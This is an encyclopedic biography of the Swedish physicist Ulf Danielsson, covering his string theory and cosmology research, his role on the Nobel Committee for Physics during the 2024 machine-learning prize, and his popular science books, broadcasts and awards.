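# Ulf Danielsson: physicist, science writer and commentator on consciousness and AI

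## Who is Ulf Danielsson, and what posts has he held?

Ulf Danielsson is a Swedish physicist who works on string theory and cosmology. He has been professor of theoretical physics at Uppsala University since 2000, and Swedish newspapers and broadcasters regularly ask him to explain physics news. In *Världen själv* (2020, in English *The World Itself*, 2023) he argued that living beings are not machines and that machines cannot be conscious, and since 2023 he has taken part in the Swedish debate on AI. He was also secretary of the Nobel Committee for Physics in 2024, when the physics prize went to two pioneers of machine learning. The way the prize works gives no reason to treat that award as evidence of his views on AI.

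Danielsson researches dark energy and string theory, with a special interest in what string theory implies for cosmology, according to *Ulf Danielsson*, a short biography from his American publisher, Bellevue Literary Press.

According to string theory, the smallest constituents of nature are tiny vibrating strings rather than point-like particles, and different vibrations appear as different particles. The aim is to reconcile quantum mechanics, the theory of the very small, with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. No experiment has confirmed the theory.

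Dark energy is the unexplained energy of empty space. It makes up about 70 per cent of the universe's content and speeds up the universe's expansion. In a 2022 interview for Uppsala University's *The professor of physics with an aptitude for popular education*, Danielsson described it as a constant energy density. Matter thins out as space expands, so a constant energy density eventually exceeds that of matter.

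### Princeton and Uppsala

Danielsson received his doctorate from Princeton University in June 1992. In the preface to his thesis, *A Study of Two Dimensional String Theory* (1992), he thanked Patrik Johansson, Anders Karlhede and Bo Sundborg, three physicists at Stockholm University. He also thanked Hector Rubinstein at Uppsala, who had guided him for several years and given him "the best advice of all, to go to Princeton". A Harold W. Dodds Fellowship paid for part of his work at Princeton.

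His supervisor was David Gross, according to his thesis and two databases, INSPIRE (*Ulf H. Danielsson*) and the Mathematics Genealogy Project (*Ulf Hans Danielsson*). The encyclopedia entry *David Gross* credits Gross with work on the heterotic string, a version of string theory that Danielsson's thesis called the most promising candidate for describing the real world. The entry also lists Frank Wilczek and Edward Witten among Gross's doctoral students. Gross shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics.

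Superstring theory needs ten dimensions of spacetime, but we observe only four. In his thesis, Danielsson noted that there seemed to be no unique way to curl up the other six, a problem string theorists still face. He therefore turned to a much simpler theory, in which the string moves in one dimension of space and one of time.

That such a theory exists at all takes some explaining. A string theory is consistent only if its equations on the surface that the string sweeps out look the same at every scale. Physicists test this with a number called the central charge, and in the kind of string theory Danielsson studied the contributions to it have to add up to 26. Normally each dimension of spacetime contributes 1, so the theory needs 26 dimensions. The two-dimensional theory gets to 26 by another route. One of its dimensions contributes the usual 1. Along the other, a background field called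 the dilaton changes at a steady rate, which a number Q measures, and this raises that dimension's contribution to 1 + 3Q². The condition is then

1 + (1 + 3Q²) = 26,

which gives Q = √8. Two dimensions are now enough.

The theory was attractive because physicists could solve it. The matrix model, then a new technique, gave exact answers at every order of the approximation scheme that string theorists normally work through term by term. Danielsson used it to derive recursion relations, formulas that build complicated quantities out of simpler ones. He also identified the theory's "special states", the remnants of the many vibrations that a string has in higher dimensions, and compared the results with those of an older method. Much of this material came from papers he had already written.

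Danielsson described the two-dimensional theory as a laboratory and wrote that physicists could learn from how string theory dealt with quantum gravity even if it turned out to be wrong. His main example was the black hole. According to Stephen Hawking, a black hole slowly evaporates by giving off random radiation, and information about whatever fell in appears to vanish with it, which quantum mechanics forbids. Most string theorists hoped that strings would preserve the information. Danielsson asked whether physicists ought to want that. Perhaps the loss was real, he suggested, and perhaps it could even supply a physical process behind the "collapse" that happens when someone measures a quantum system, which the standard theory leaves obscure. He offered this as speculation and did not pursue it in the thesis. He also asked whether string theory's answer is the one that holds in nature.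 Both ideas are unusual in the introduction to a dissertation on string theory.

INSPIRE, which covers the literature of particle physics, lists no postdoctoral post between his Princeton doctorate and Uppsala. Uppsala University dates his chair in theoretical physics to 2000. From 2011 to 2014 he was vice-rector for its Disciplinary Domain of Science and Technology, one of the large divisions that group the university's faculties. This is the only senior management post in the university's summary of his career.

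He received the Göran Gustafsson Prize for physics in 2008 and the Thuréus Prize in 2009. He has also received awards for popular science, which outnumber these. According to Nordin Agency, which represents him as an author, he has been a member of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences since 2009. By 2022 he also belonged to Uppsala's Royal Society of Sciences and to the Royal Society of Arts and Sciences.

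Danielsson described his research modestly in the 2022 interview with the university. "You find some little corner, some little mathematical problem", he said, and you build on what others have done. Someone else may turn the result into a realistic model, another physicist may adapt the model to observations, and yet another may make the observations. He regards the mathematics as a tool, not the goal. He was much more excited about teaching electromagnetism, where students can follow the equations from one to the next and use them to explain experiments they could have done themselves.

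### The Nobel Committee for Physics

Membership of the Academy made Danielsson eligible to serve on its Nobel physics committee, which has brought him an international audience. Founded in 1739, the Academy has awarded the physics prize since 1901. It has about 440 Swedish and 175 foreign members, according to the Nobel Prize's *The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences*, and it appoints a small committee for three years at a time to do the preparatory work for the prize.

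The committee considers only candidates named by qualified nominators, who receive a formal letter of invitation. It assesses the candidates with the help of specially appointed experts and then makes a proposal to the Academy, whose members decide and are free to depart from the proposal. The Nobel Foundation's statutes require the nominations, and the related investigations and opinions, to stay secret for 50 years. Until then, outsiders learn only who won and the official reasons.

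Danielsson helped present the 2020 prize, which was close to his own field. Half of it went to Roger Penrose, who had proved that general relativity predicts black holes even when the collapsing star is not perfectly symmetrical. Reinhard Genzel and Andrea Ghez shared the other half. Their teams had tracked stars near the centre of the Milky Way and found that they orbit an invisible, compact object about four million times as heavy as the Sun.

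The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences put Danielsson on the panel at the press conference, beside its secretary general, Göran K. Hansson, and the committee's chair, David Haviland. The Nobel Prize's *Prize announcement* records that the journalist Joanna Rose interviewed him about the award straight after the announcement on 6 October 2020. The Uppsala interview took place on the day in 2022 when astronomers released the first image of that same object at the centre of the galaxy, and reporters were already calling him for comment.

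In 2020 the Academy described him only as a member of the committee. The Nobel Prize's *Nobel Committee for Physics 2021* lists him as one of two co-opted members, alongside six ordinary ones, with Gunnar Ingelman, a particle physicist also from Uppsala, as secretary. The Nobel Prize's *Nobel Committee for Physics 2024* lists Danielsson as an ordinary member and the secretary, with Ellen Moons as chair. He therefore became secretary after the 2021 roster and no later than 2024, but these rosters don't show whether he directly succeeded Ingelman.

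He was still on the committee in 2025. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' educational poster on that year's physics prize, *Nobelpriset 2025 i fysik* (2025), names Danielsson first among three editors from the committee. The press seating plan for the December ceremony (Nobel Prize, 2025) puts him in the same row as Moons and several other committee members. Neither document gives his office, so it is unclear whether he was still secretary.

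It is uncertain whether Danielsson was still a member of the Nobel Committee for Physics in 2026. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026), quotes the committee's new chair, Mark Pearce, and mentions no other member.

### The 2024 prize for machine learning

John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. It learns from examples by adjusting those strengths. Both men took their methods from the physics of materials with very many interacting parts, though some physicists publicly asked what the work had to do with physics.

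Hopfield's network of 1982 is a memory. Each unit *i* has a value *s* of +1 or −1, like a small magnet that points up or down, and a connection of strength *w* joins each pair of units. The whole network then has an energy, by the same formula that physicists use for magnets:

E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

To store a picture, one sets the connections so that the picture's pattern of +1 and −1 is at a low point of the energy. Given a damaged copy, the network flips units one at a time, whenever a flip lowers the energy, until it reaches the nearest low point. If the damage is not too great, that is the original picture.

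Hinton and colleagues added chance to this scheme in the 1980s. In their Boltzmann machine, the probability of a pattern falls exponentially as its energy rises, as in Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century description of the states of a gas. Training changes the connections until the patterns the network produces statistically resemble the training examples. The network can then recognise similar patterns and generate new ones. Today's large AI systems use other designs, but this work was part of the research that led to them.

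None of this shows what Danielsson, the committee's secretary, thinks about AI. He had one voice in a committee whose proposal then went to the whole Academy. Any doubts or enthusiasm he had about the choice would be in files that stay closed until the 2070s. The Academy gave the award for discoveries and inventions, without taking a position on whether a neural network understands anything or has experiences. A physicist can believe that Hopfield's and Hinton's methods deserved the prize and that no machine will ever be conscious.

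The prize was not an endorsement of where AI is heading, either. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) recalled in *Nobeldagen! Nu med AI-tema!* that Hinton, one of the winners, joined the Stockholm press conference on 8 October by telephone and said he worried that the work could end in systems more intelligent than people, which then take control. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about such risks, and that year he also signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Häggström found the award piquant given these warnings, since Alfred Nobel's will reserves the prizes for those who have been of the greatest benefit to humankind. Danielsson disagrees with much of the AI world on a different question, whether a computer could have a mind at all, and he had set out his view in print four years before the prize.

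## What has he worked on in string theory and cosmology?

After his thesis, Danielsson turned to cosmology. Strings, if they exist, are far too small for today's accelerators to detect, so he has looked for their effects in the early universe, dark energy and black holes. He and his colleagues have proposed several things that astronomers and experimenters could look for, but nobody has found any yet.

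### Traces of very high energies

Most cosmologists think the universe went through inflation, a very brief period of extremely fast expansion, just after the Big Bang. Inflation stretched tiny quantum fluctuations into slight differences in density, which later grew into galaxies. The fluctuations also left faint patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see.

To predict these patterns, physicists need to know what state the fluctuations started in. Brandenberger and Martin (2012) pointed out in *Trans-Planckian Issues for Inflationary Cosmology* that many of them may once have been shorter than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Nobody knows what laws apply at such lengths. The usual assumption is that the fluctuations began as empty space in the infinite past, when they were infinitely short. In *A note on inflation and transplanckian physics* (2002), Danielsson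 called this a reasonable first guess but said that nothing justified it.

The word "empty" is ambiguous in an expanding universe, because a state without particles at one moment generally contains some later. The ambiguity disappears only for waves so short that the expansion hardly affects them.

Danielsson therefore followed each wave only from the moment when its momentum had fallen to a cutoff, Λ, the energy at which unknown physics takes over. At that moment he put the wave in the state with the least possible quantum uncertainty, and from then on he used the ordinary equations. He did not claim that this was the true starting state. He thought it as plausible as the usual one, so that the gap between the two results would show how uncertain the predictions of inflation are. For the strength of the fluctuations, P, he found

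P = (H/2π)² [1 − (H/Λ) sin(2Λ/H)],

where H is the expansion rate during inflation, expressed as an energy. The factor in front is the standard result, and the rest is his correction.

Suppose that Λ is 100 times H. The sine of 200 (in radians) is −0.87, so the fluctuations are 0.87 per cent stronger than in the standard theory. If H then falls by 1 per cent, as it gradually does in many models of inflation, the sine becomes +0.82 and the fluctuations are 0.81 per cent weaker than in the standard theory. Waves of different wavelengths pass the cutoff at different times, when H has different values, so the strength of the fluctuations should rise and fall repeatedly with wavelength.

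Danielsson called a ratio of 100 a "very optimistic scenario", with the cutoff at the energy where strings become visible. If the cutoff is the higher Planck energy, he estimated the correction at one part in 10,000 at most. Other physicists argued that the correction could be no larger than (H/Λ)², or 0.01 per cent for a ratio of 100. Danielsson sided with those who replied that this smaller estimate did not allow for unknown physics that might leave the waves in an excited state.

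The Planck satellite, which mapped the microwave background from 2009 to 2013, found no convincing evidence of ripples. Its data rule out large ripples, but it could have missed one of one per cent or less.

### Does string theory allow an accelerating universe?

In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. De Sitter space is a universe with positive vacuum energy, whose expansion accelerates. String theory describes anti-de Sitter space, which has negative vacuum energy, far more easily.

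The difficulty lies in the six extra dimensions, whose sizes and shapes can change, altering the energy of empty space. A lasting universe needs a vacuum, a state in which the dimensions stay put, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. For de Sitter space, the bottom of the valley must also lie above zero energy. The vacuum can be what physicists call metastable, meaning that the valley need not be the deepest, since a universe could spend billions of years there before tunnelling out.

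Many string theorists came to believe in a "landscape" of some 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua, including ours. In *What if string theory has no de Sitter vacua?* (2018), Danielsson and Thomas Van Riet, a physicist at Leuven, replied that nobody had rigorously constructed a de Sitter vacuum in four dimensions. They accused their field of circular reasoning. In their view, string theorists liked the theory and saw that the universe was accelerating, so they assumed that the theory must allow such a universe and then accepted rough calculations that seemed to confirm it. In the simplest class of models, a search of about 1,000 candidates had found only unstable ones.

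The best-known construction, from 2003, is called KKLT after Shamit Kachru, Renata Kallosh, Andrei Linde and Sandip Trivedi. It starts with fluxes, fields that run through the extra dimensions rather like magnetic field lines. These fix the dimensions' shapes but not their overall volume. A quantum effect then fixes the volume. It arises on a stack of branes, which are membrane-like objects on which strings can end. The result is a stable vacuum with negative energy, which is anti-de Sitter space. Finally, an anti-brane, which has the opposite charge to a brane, raises the vacuum's energy above zero.

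Too much energy would destroy the valley, so KKLT placed the anti-brane in a "throat", a region whose strong curvature greatly reduces the anti-brane's energy. That energy also varies slowly with the volume, while the valley's sides are steep, so the whole valley should rise almost evenly.

Danielsson and Van Riet doubted this, partly because of the way flux gathers around the anti-brane. Early calculations gave the flux an infinite density there. Later work removed the infinity, but they suspected the remaining build-up could still make the vacuum collapse. They also cited a calculation by Moritz, Retolaza and Westphal in all ten dimensions, which suggested that the anti-brane disturbs the volume so much that the energy never becomes positive. Sethi had questioned KKLT's starting point, in which fluxes break supersymmetry, a symmetry between matter particles and force particles that helps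 to keep string vacua stable. He argued that without it, small corrections would set the extra dimensions moving before the quantum effect could hold them.

Defenders of KKLT redid the ten-dimensional calculation, and in 2019 Kachru and three colleagues published a version that agreed exactly with the original four-dimensional result. In 2024 Moritz, whose earlier calculation had supported the sceptics, joined Liam McAllister and two others in publishing explicit candidates for KKLT vacua with positive energy. The candidates are valid to a first approximation, but the four physicists left open whether they remain valid under finer corrections.

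Danielsson and Van Riet had asked for one example explicit enough for others to test thoroughly, even if it was no use for describing our universe. The 2024 candidates come closer to that than anything available in 2018, and they make it harder to argue that string theory forbids de Sitter space altogether. But in 2026 Danielsson still wrote that there was no trusted example.

### A universe on the surface of a bubble

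If string theory has no de Sitter vacuum, dark energy needs another explanation. String theory could be wrong, or dark energy could be slowly fading. Danielsson preferred a third possibility, that our universe is a brane in a larger space. Banerjee, Danielsson and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *Emergent de Sitter Cosmology from Decaying AdS*, and the model was later called the dark bubble.

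The model begins with a five-dimensional anti-de Sitter space that lacks supersymmetry and is therefore unstable. Eventually a bubble of more stable space forms in it, as steam bubbles form in boiling water. The bubble's wall is a brane with three dimensions of space, and we live on it. As the bubble grows, the galaxies on its surface move apart, as they do in the balloon analogy that popular books often use for the expanding universe.

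The wall has a tension, σ, that pulls it inward. The change from one kind of space to the other releases energy, which pushes it outward. The bubble can form and grow only if the tension is below a critical value,

σ_c = 3(k₋ − k₊) / (8πG₅),

where k₋ and k₊ measure the curvature of space inside and outside the bubble, and G₅ is the strength of gravity in five dimensions. If a is the bubble's radius and ȧ the speed at which it grows, the universe on the wall expands according to

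(ȧ/a)² = −1/a² + (8πG₄/3)(σ_c − σ),

where G₄ is the strength of gravity that we measure. Cosmologists use the same equation for a universe that curves back on itself and contains only dark energy. The amount by which the tension falls short of the critical value plays the part of the dark energy. Because a bubble with too much tension cannot form, the dark energy has to be positive. The instability that spoils other attempts to build an accelerating universe is what makes this one accelerate.

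Matter was harder to include, because energy placed on the wall seems at first to count as negative. The 2018 solution treated particles as the ends of strings that stretch outward into the fifth dimension. As the wall moves out, it absorbs the strings, which supplies the energy that keeps the particles' mass constant. Danielsson and Giri (2025), in *Weak gravity at micron scales from dark bubble cosmology*, found that ordinary matter on the wall also works if one imposes a suitable condition on the fifth dimension far outside the bubble.

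They also found that gravity should fade at short distances. The distance in question, L, is the curvature scale of the fifth dimension, and in this model the amount of dark energy determines it. On a logarithmic scale, L lies halfway between the Planck length and the size of the observable universe, which puts it at around a hundredth of a millimetre. At larger distances r, the gravitational potential of a mass M is

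V(r) = −G₄M [1/r − 3L²/(2r³) + …].

At a distance of ten times L, about a tenth of a millimetre, the second term makes the potential 1.5 per cent weaker than Newton's. Most other theories with extra dimensions predict stronger gravity at short distances, so a tabletop experiment could distinguish this theory from them. Experiments already test gravity at roughly this scale.

Danielsson and Giri (2026) reviewed the model in *Dark bubbles, dark dimensions and fat gravitons* and listed further predictions. Space should have a slight positive curvature, just below what astronomers can now detect. Strings should appear at energies of tens of trillions of electronvolts, somewhat higher than present accelerators can reach. In their account, the bubble formed around a five-dimensional black hole, whose contents became the matter in our universe.

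They assumed that string theory describes our world and asked what else would then have to be true, rather than deriving these predictions from string theory alone. Their precedent is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which gave correct numbers before quantum mechanics existed. The comparison describes the method fairly, but Bohr's model matched measurements that physicists already had, while no measurements have yet tested the dark bubble's distinctive predictions.

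Danielsson and Giri acknowledged that the model also has gaps. Nobody has fully derived it from string theory or shown how the known particles would arise on the wall. The condition outside the bubble is an extra assumption, and ordinary gravity depends on it. As of 2025, they had not analysed whether the bubble would survive small disturbances.

### Shells in place of black holes

A year before the dark bubble, Danielsson, Dibitetto and Giri (2017) proposed a different bubble in *Black holes as bubbles of AdS*. They suggested that a collapsing star forms a thin shell with anti-de Sitter space inside it instead of a black hole. A black hole's horizon, the surface from which nothing returns, gives rise to the puzzle of lost information that Danielsson had discussed in his thesis.

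They assumed that our space is metastable and could turn into anti-de Sitter space. In empty space this almost never happens. The chance that a bubble of radius r forms is roughly e^(−πr²/4), with r in Planck lengths, which is practically zero for any bubble of visible size.

A collapsing star makes the bubble far more likely to form. If the bubble forms right on top of the infalling matter, the matter turns into a gas of strings on the bubble's wall. This gas has about e^(πr²) possible arrangements, and an outcome that can happen in more ways is more likely. Multiplying the original probability by this number gives e^(3πr²/4), which is so large that the bubble is bound to form.

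The shell comes to rest at

r = 9GM/4c²,

where M is its mass, G is Newton's constant and c is the speed of light. This is 12.5 per cent larger than the horizon of a black hole of the same mass. The massive object at the centre of the Milky Way would have a horizon with a radius of about 12 million kilometres. The shell's radius would be about 13 million.

Such a shell would collapse or fly apart at the slightest push if left to itself. Danielsson and colleagues avoided this with the Unruh effect, by which empty space appears warm to an accelerating observer. A shell that resists gravity is accelerating, and its acceleration increases when it is squeezed. If the gas takes energy from the wall and warms up accordingly, its pressure rises and pushes the shell back out. The researchers assumed this exchange of energy rather than deriving it from the behaviour of the strings.

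In *Dynamics and Observational Signatures of Shell-like Black Hole Mimickers*, Danielsson, Lehner and Pretorius (2021) found versions of the exchange for which the shell survives being squeezed or stretched evenly from all sides. Two merging shells would need to be stable against every other kind of disturbance as well.

In *Exploring Black Hole Mimickers* (2024), Giri, Danielsson and colleagues worked out how astronomers could recognise a shell. Because it is larger than a black hole, it would change the dark central region in images from the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes. A rotating shell would also bend light into a ring of a slightly different shape. Two shells circling each other would each deform a little under the other's gravity, unlike black holes in Einstein's theory. The deformation would shift the timing of their gravitational waves.

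Some of these differences are small, around one per cent for the shape of a rotating shell's gravity. To look black, the shell must also absorb nearly all the light that falls on it. Giri and colleagues showed that a material in which light travels extremely slowly would do this, but they did not calculate whether the strings would form such a material. They also did not simulate a merger of two shells, so gravitational-wave astronomers have no complete signal to search for.

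*Quantum nucleation of black hole mimickers via chaos dominated tunneling* (2026) returns to how a shell forms and derives that its area can take only certain values, separated by steps that depend on the strength of gravity. In their 2025 paper, Danielsson and Giri also suggested, as speculation, how the shells might fit into the dark bubble. When a large black hole is about to form, a second bubble could appear in the fifth dimension and collide with ours, and we would see the result as a shell.

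### The wait for evidence

In 2011 Danielsson expressed hope that particle physics and cosmology would soon offer ways to test string theory. His comment appeared in Uppsala University's *Physics luminaries Hawking and Greene to participate in Uppsala conference* (2011), which announced that Uppsala would host Strings, the field's leading conference, from 27 June to 2 July. The conference had never before come to Sweden, and several hundred participants were expected, including Stephen Hawking, Brian Greene and Andrei Linde.

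Physicists had hoped that the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, would find the particles that supersymmetry predicts. It found the Higgs particle, which completed the existing theory, but nothing beyond that theory.

String theory still had no experimental support in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Picture of universe getting clearer*, an interview with Danielsson. He thought physicists knew less about dark matter, the invisible matter that makes up about a quarter of the universe, than they had believed 20 years earlier. He said of dark energy, "We simply don't know what it is." He said the next great discovery might be only a few years away, or "maybe it will take a thousand years".

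## How did he become a public voice for physics in Sweden?

Danielsson began by giving physics lectures to the public alongside his university teaching. The lectures grew into his first book, *Stjärnor och äpplen som faller* ("Stars and Apples That Fall", 2003). In *Physik für Poeten*, a review of the German edition, Horeis called the book a surprise success in Sweden. Danielsson has published a book every few years since, and the later ones go well beyond physics.

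### From falling apples to the dark universe

The first book covers physics from ancient Greek astronomy to modern cosmology. Danielsson explains relativity, light, black holes, quantum theory and the structure of matter, from atoms down to quarks and strings. He presents the ideas as they developed historically, including the mistakes. He discusses Goethe's ideas about colour and the astronomer Fred Hoyle's steady-state theory, in which the universe had no beginning. The German edition was published as "Physics for Poets", a title Horeis found misleading because the book has little to do with poetry apart from some literary digressions. Nordin Agency also lists Norwegian and Dutch translations.

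*Den bästa av världar* ("The Best of Worlds") followed in 2008 and won the Siri Prize that year. Its title recalls the philosopher Leibniz's claim that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

In *Mörkret vid tidens ände* ("The Darkness at the End of Time"), Danielsson (2015) starts by asking why it is dark at night, a question he admits sounds a little silly. The German astronomer Heinrich Wilhelm Olbers asked it in 1823. In an endless, unchanging universe full of stars, every line of sight would eventually end on a star, and the whole sky would shine like the Sun. The night is dark mainly because the universe has a finite age, so light from the most distant regions has not had time to reach us. Danielsson then turns to dark matter, dark energy and whatever came before the Big Bang. He numbered the foreword −2, the chapter on black holes *i* (the square root of −1) and the epilogue ∞.

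Much of the book is about ignorance. Danielsson recalled that Lord Kelvin argued at the end of the nineteenth century that physics was complete except for a couple of details. Those details led to quantum mechanics and relativity. Danielsson did not think physicists were close to a final theory in 2015 either, although string theorists had hoped to find one. He told readers that later research might overturn much of what he wrote, in which case "the author didn't know any better".

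The philosopher Lars Bergström (2015), in a review also titled *Mörkret vid tidens ände*, thought that Danielsson was still too sure of some things. Danielsson had used the anthropic principle to explain why there is just the right amount of dark energy for galaxies and people to exist. If there are very many universes and the amount varies among them by chance, it is no surprise that we find ourselves in one with a suitable amount, because people can live only there. Danielsson concluded that looking for a deeper cause would then be pointless.

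Bergström asked how anyone could know that, since an undiscovered law of nature might fix the amount. He also found it hard to imagine an observation that could contradict the idea of many universes. He added that a large number of universes proves nothing by itself, since there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1 and none of them is 7.

This last objection relates to Danielsson's own research. A multiverse can explain our good luck only if its underlying laws allow at least one universe like ours. Danielsson had told his readers that nobody knew how to combine string theory with positive dark energy, and in 2018 he and Van Riet centred their criticism of the "landscape" of string vacua on that problem. His research that year was less favourable to the multiverse than his popular book had been three years earlier.

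### A physicist on the climate

His next book, *Vårt klot så ömkligt litet* (roughly "Our Globe So Pitifully Small"), was about climate change. Fri Tanke published it in 2016. Nordin Agency dates it to 2017, but the typeset pages are dated 21 August 2016, and the author note on the Goodreads page for *The World Itself* also gives 2016.

Danielsson opened with the autumn of 2015, the warmest he had ever known. On the fourth Sunday of Advent it was 12 degrees in Uppsala, the same temperature as on that year's unusually cool Midsummer. Scientists often warn against treating a single warm day as evidence of climate change. Danielsson agreed that only statistics can establish the trend, but argued that once they have, a teacher may use personal experience to make the numbers concrete. He thought it absurd to explain away every odd day just to show off one's statistics.

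In January 2016, some people took a huge snowstorm on the American east coast as proof that global warming was nonsense. Danielsson explained that heavy snow needs moisture more than extreme cold. Warm air can hold more water than cold air, and when the two meet, the water falls as rain or snow. A warmer Atlantic therefore supplies more moisture for snowstorms, as long as there is still enough cold air near the poles.

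Danielsson thought the governments at the Paris climate conference of December 2015 had failed to agree on sufficient measures, and that their ministers should have had the courage to call the meeting a catastrophe. Every country had now accepted what scientists had been saying for decades, but he compared this to the Catholic Church admitting, centuries late, that the Earth moves round the Sun.

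Danielsson, a string theorist, wrote about this subject because he had decided that he could not rely on politicians and the media and had to read the scientific sources himself. Much of the subject is physics, which he was well equipped to follow, and he felt a responsibility to contribute. He also thought that many researchers were softening their message because the public did not want prophecies of doom, and he called this a mistake. In his view, scientists should not act like politicians or compromise their credibility, even for a good cause.

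He described his perspective as existential, and was convinced that our way of life would have to change whether or not we solved the climate problem. The book's chapter titles run from "How winds blow" to "The art of growing cucumbers". He then turned to philosophy and consciousness in *Världen själv* (2020).

### Extraterrestrials and a novelist

Danielsson poses as the editor of *Handbok för medborgare i universum* (2022) ("Handbook for Citizens of the Universe"), illustrated by Johannes Heldén. Its fictional author is the Intergalactic Interest Organisation (IIO), which has been supplying such handbooks to civilisations for about ten billion years and has put humanity on its red list of endangered species. The IIO hopes that humans will make wiser decisions if someone sums up what they already know and puts it in a larger perspective.

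The joke also solves a problem for Danielsson. Superior beings ought to know better physics than ours, and he has none to offer. He therefore gives the IIO tedious directives that forbid it to reveal anything about energy, transport, biology or computing that we would misuse, or to correct certain mistakes of ours, some of them laughable. The reader gets the physics of 2022, with a warning that parts of it are wrong.

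Each chapter ends with exercises by the human editor, which the IIO approved without being much impressed. The IIO adds one that it has set for every species, asking what obituary readers would like humanity to have and what it would take to earn a pass mark once the last human is gone. The tone is much lighter than in the climate book, but the worry is similar. The IIO has often seen species grow lazy as technology makes their lives easier, and forget that knowledge takes effort to maintain.

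In 2025, Danielsson told Uppsala University that he was "absolutely convinced we are not alone" in the universe. He regards life as a natural process that begins when conditions are right, and he mentioned Mars and the ice-covered seas of Jupiter's and Saturn's moons as places that might have microbes or something similar. Astronomers estimate that the Milky Way could contain hundreds of millions of Earth-like planets, though nobody knows how often life begins on such planets.

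Danielsson wrote his 2025 book, *Människan är ett mirakel* ("Human Life is a Miracle"), with the novelist Björn Ranelid after the two disagreed in a discussion on *30 minuter*, a programme on the public broadcaster SVT. "Instead of arguing, we decided to talk and write a book together", Danielsson said. The book is a kind of exchange of letters, in which each takes up the same topics from his own perspective. Danielsson said that it was not a polemic and that its core was their shared wonder at existence. Carsten Palmer Schale, who reviewed it for the magazine *Opulens*, called it a book to devour.

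### Radio, television and the stage

Danielsson began broadcasting on science programmes and later appeared on entertainment programmes too. He has been a frequent guest on SVT's science programme *Vetenskapens värld* and on Swedish Radio's science programme *Vetandets värld* and philosophy programme *Filosofiska rummet*. The popular science magazine *Forskning & Framsteg* has also used him often.

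In 2010 he hosted *Sommar*, a summer series on Swedish Radio's talk channel, P1, in which well-known people talk about their lives and ideas and choose the music. The Swedish Humanists' association (Humanisterna, 2015) confirms the year, and Goodreads gives the date as 22 July. In Sweden, being invited to host *Sommar* is a common sign that someone has become a public figure.

According to the same Goodreads note, he competed in SVT's travel quiz *På spåret* in 2013 and 2014. His teammate was Martina Thun, a presenter of *Morgonpasset*, the morning show on Swedish Radio's youth channel, P3. He had been a guest on that show several times. He later appeared on SVT's *Muren*. In October 2024, Uppsala University's *Sveriges Radio P1* (2024) announced him as a panellist, with Camilla Lif and Per Naroskin, on *Spanarna*, a P1 programme whose guests identify trends and use them to predict the future.

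Danielsson's *Performance Lecture: On the Universe* premiered at the Royal Dramatic Theatre in Stockholm on 10 April 2018. It was the second in a series meant to convey research with the tools of theatre, according to the Nobel Prize Museum's *Physicist Ulf Danielsson to give a performance lecture on the universe*. The robotics researcher Danica Kragic Jensfelt had given the first. Danielsson talked about black holes, the multiverse and what will happen when the last star goes out. Tobias Theorell directed the performance, which also featured John Österlund, a child actor from the theatre's production of Roald Dahl's *The Witches*. Danielsson later told Uppsala University that he had enjoyed working with the drama and weaving a narrative into "a greater history".

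He apparently appeared on another Stockholm stage the next evening, Wednesday 11 April. The programme for *If Ever in Range*, a dance performance at Dansens Hus, lists him as speaking after the show about how the cosmic and the microscopic meet in the human world.

He has also recorded podcasts. In one, he talked to Gustav Källstrand about why time only moves forwards and whether it has a beginning and an end. The Nobel Prize Museum announced that podcast in *The universe from beginning to end with Ulf Danielsson*.

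### Why he does it

In 2022 Danielsson told Uppsala University that he did this work mainly out of curiosity and because of a world view in which he tries "to make everything fit together". In 2015 he had put more weight on the public. He told Humanisterna that people were challenging the scientific view of the world in various ways, and that he wanted to make science accessible, comprehensible and fun for everyone, including those outside the universities.

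By 2025 he was also describing popularisation as part of his research. He told Uppsala University that to explain something complicated, you have to simplify it and find helpful images, and that you then see connections you had missed. He called this "enormously rewarding" for his research and creativity.

He did not name a result that came about in this way, so the claim is hard to check. It is plausible, though, because research keeps him in his "little corner" and writing for the public gives him a reason to think about the whole. The subjects of his research and his popular writing also overlap. He was explaining the conflict between string theory and dark energy to general readers three years before he and his colleagues proposed the dark bubble as a way around it, though that does not prove that the book led to the model.

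He also hopes that science will make people humbler. He said in the same interview that humans are fragile beings who depend completely on one planet, and that "we are not outside nature, we're part of it". He thinks that people have not fully understood this, and that this is one reason they have damaged the Earth's climate.

### Prizes and an asteroid

Danielsson won his first award for popular work, the Disa Prize, in 2005. Uppsala University and a local bookshop founded the prize to encourage popular science writing, according to Uppsala University's *The Disa Prize*. It is worth 50,000 kronor, and its statutes favour writers with a connection to Uppsala.

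In 2015 the Swedish Humanists (Humanisterna) gave Danielsson their Hedenius Prize, named after the philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, whose book *Tro och vetande* ("Faith and Knowledge", 1949) set off a fierce debate about Christianity in Sweden. The prize rewards work for humanism, rationalism and scientific knowledge, especially critical scrutiny of religion and pseudoscience. Without mentioning religion, the jury praised his books, lectures and media work, his lively and curious tone, and his consistent support for rational discussion of reality and our place in it.

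Of his awards, Danielsson singles out the Harry Martinson Prize, which he received in 2016. Martinson was a Swedish poet and Nobel laureate who wrote *Aniara*, an epic about a spaceship lost in space, and Danielsson had put some of Martinson's lines at the front of the climate book. Danielsson told Uppsala University that Martinson started from literature and moved towards science, whereas he himself had started "somewhere quite different" and tried to move the other way. He added that he could not write like Martinson, but had come far enough to be noticed by people who appreciate the poet.

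In 2022 the King of Sweden awarded him the Seraphim Medal for outstanding popular education as a theoretical physicist.

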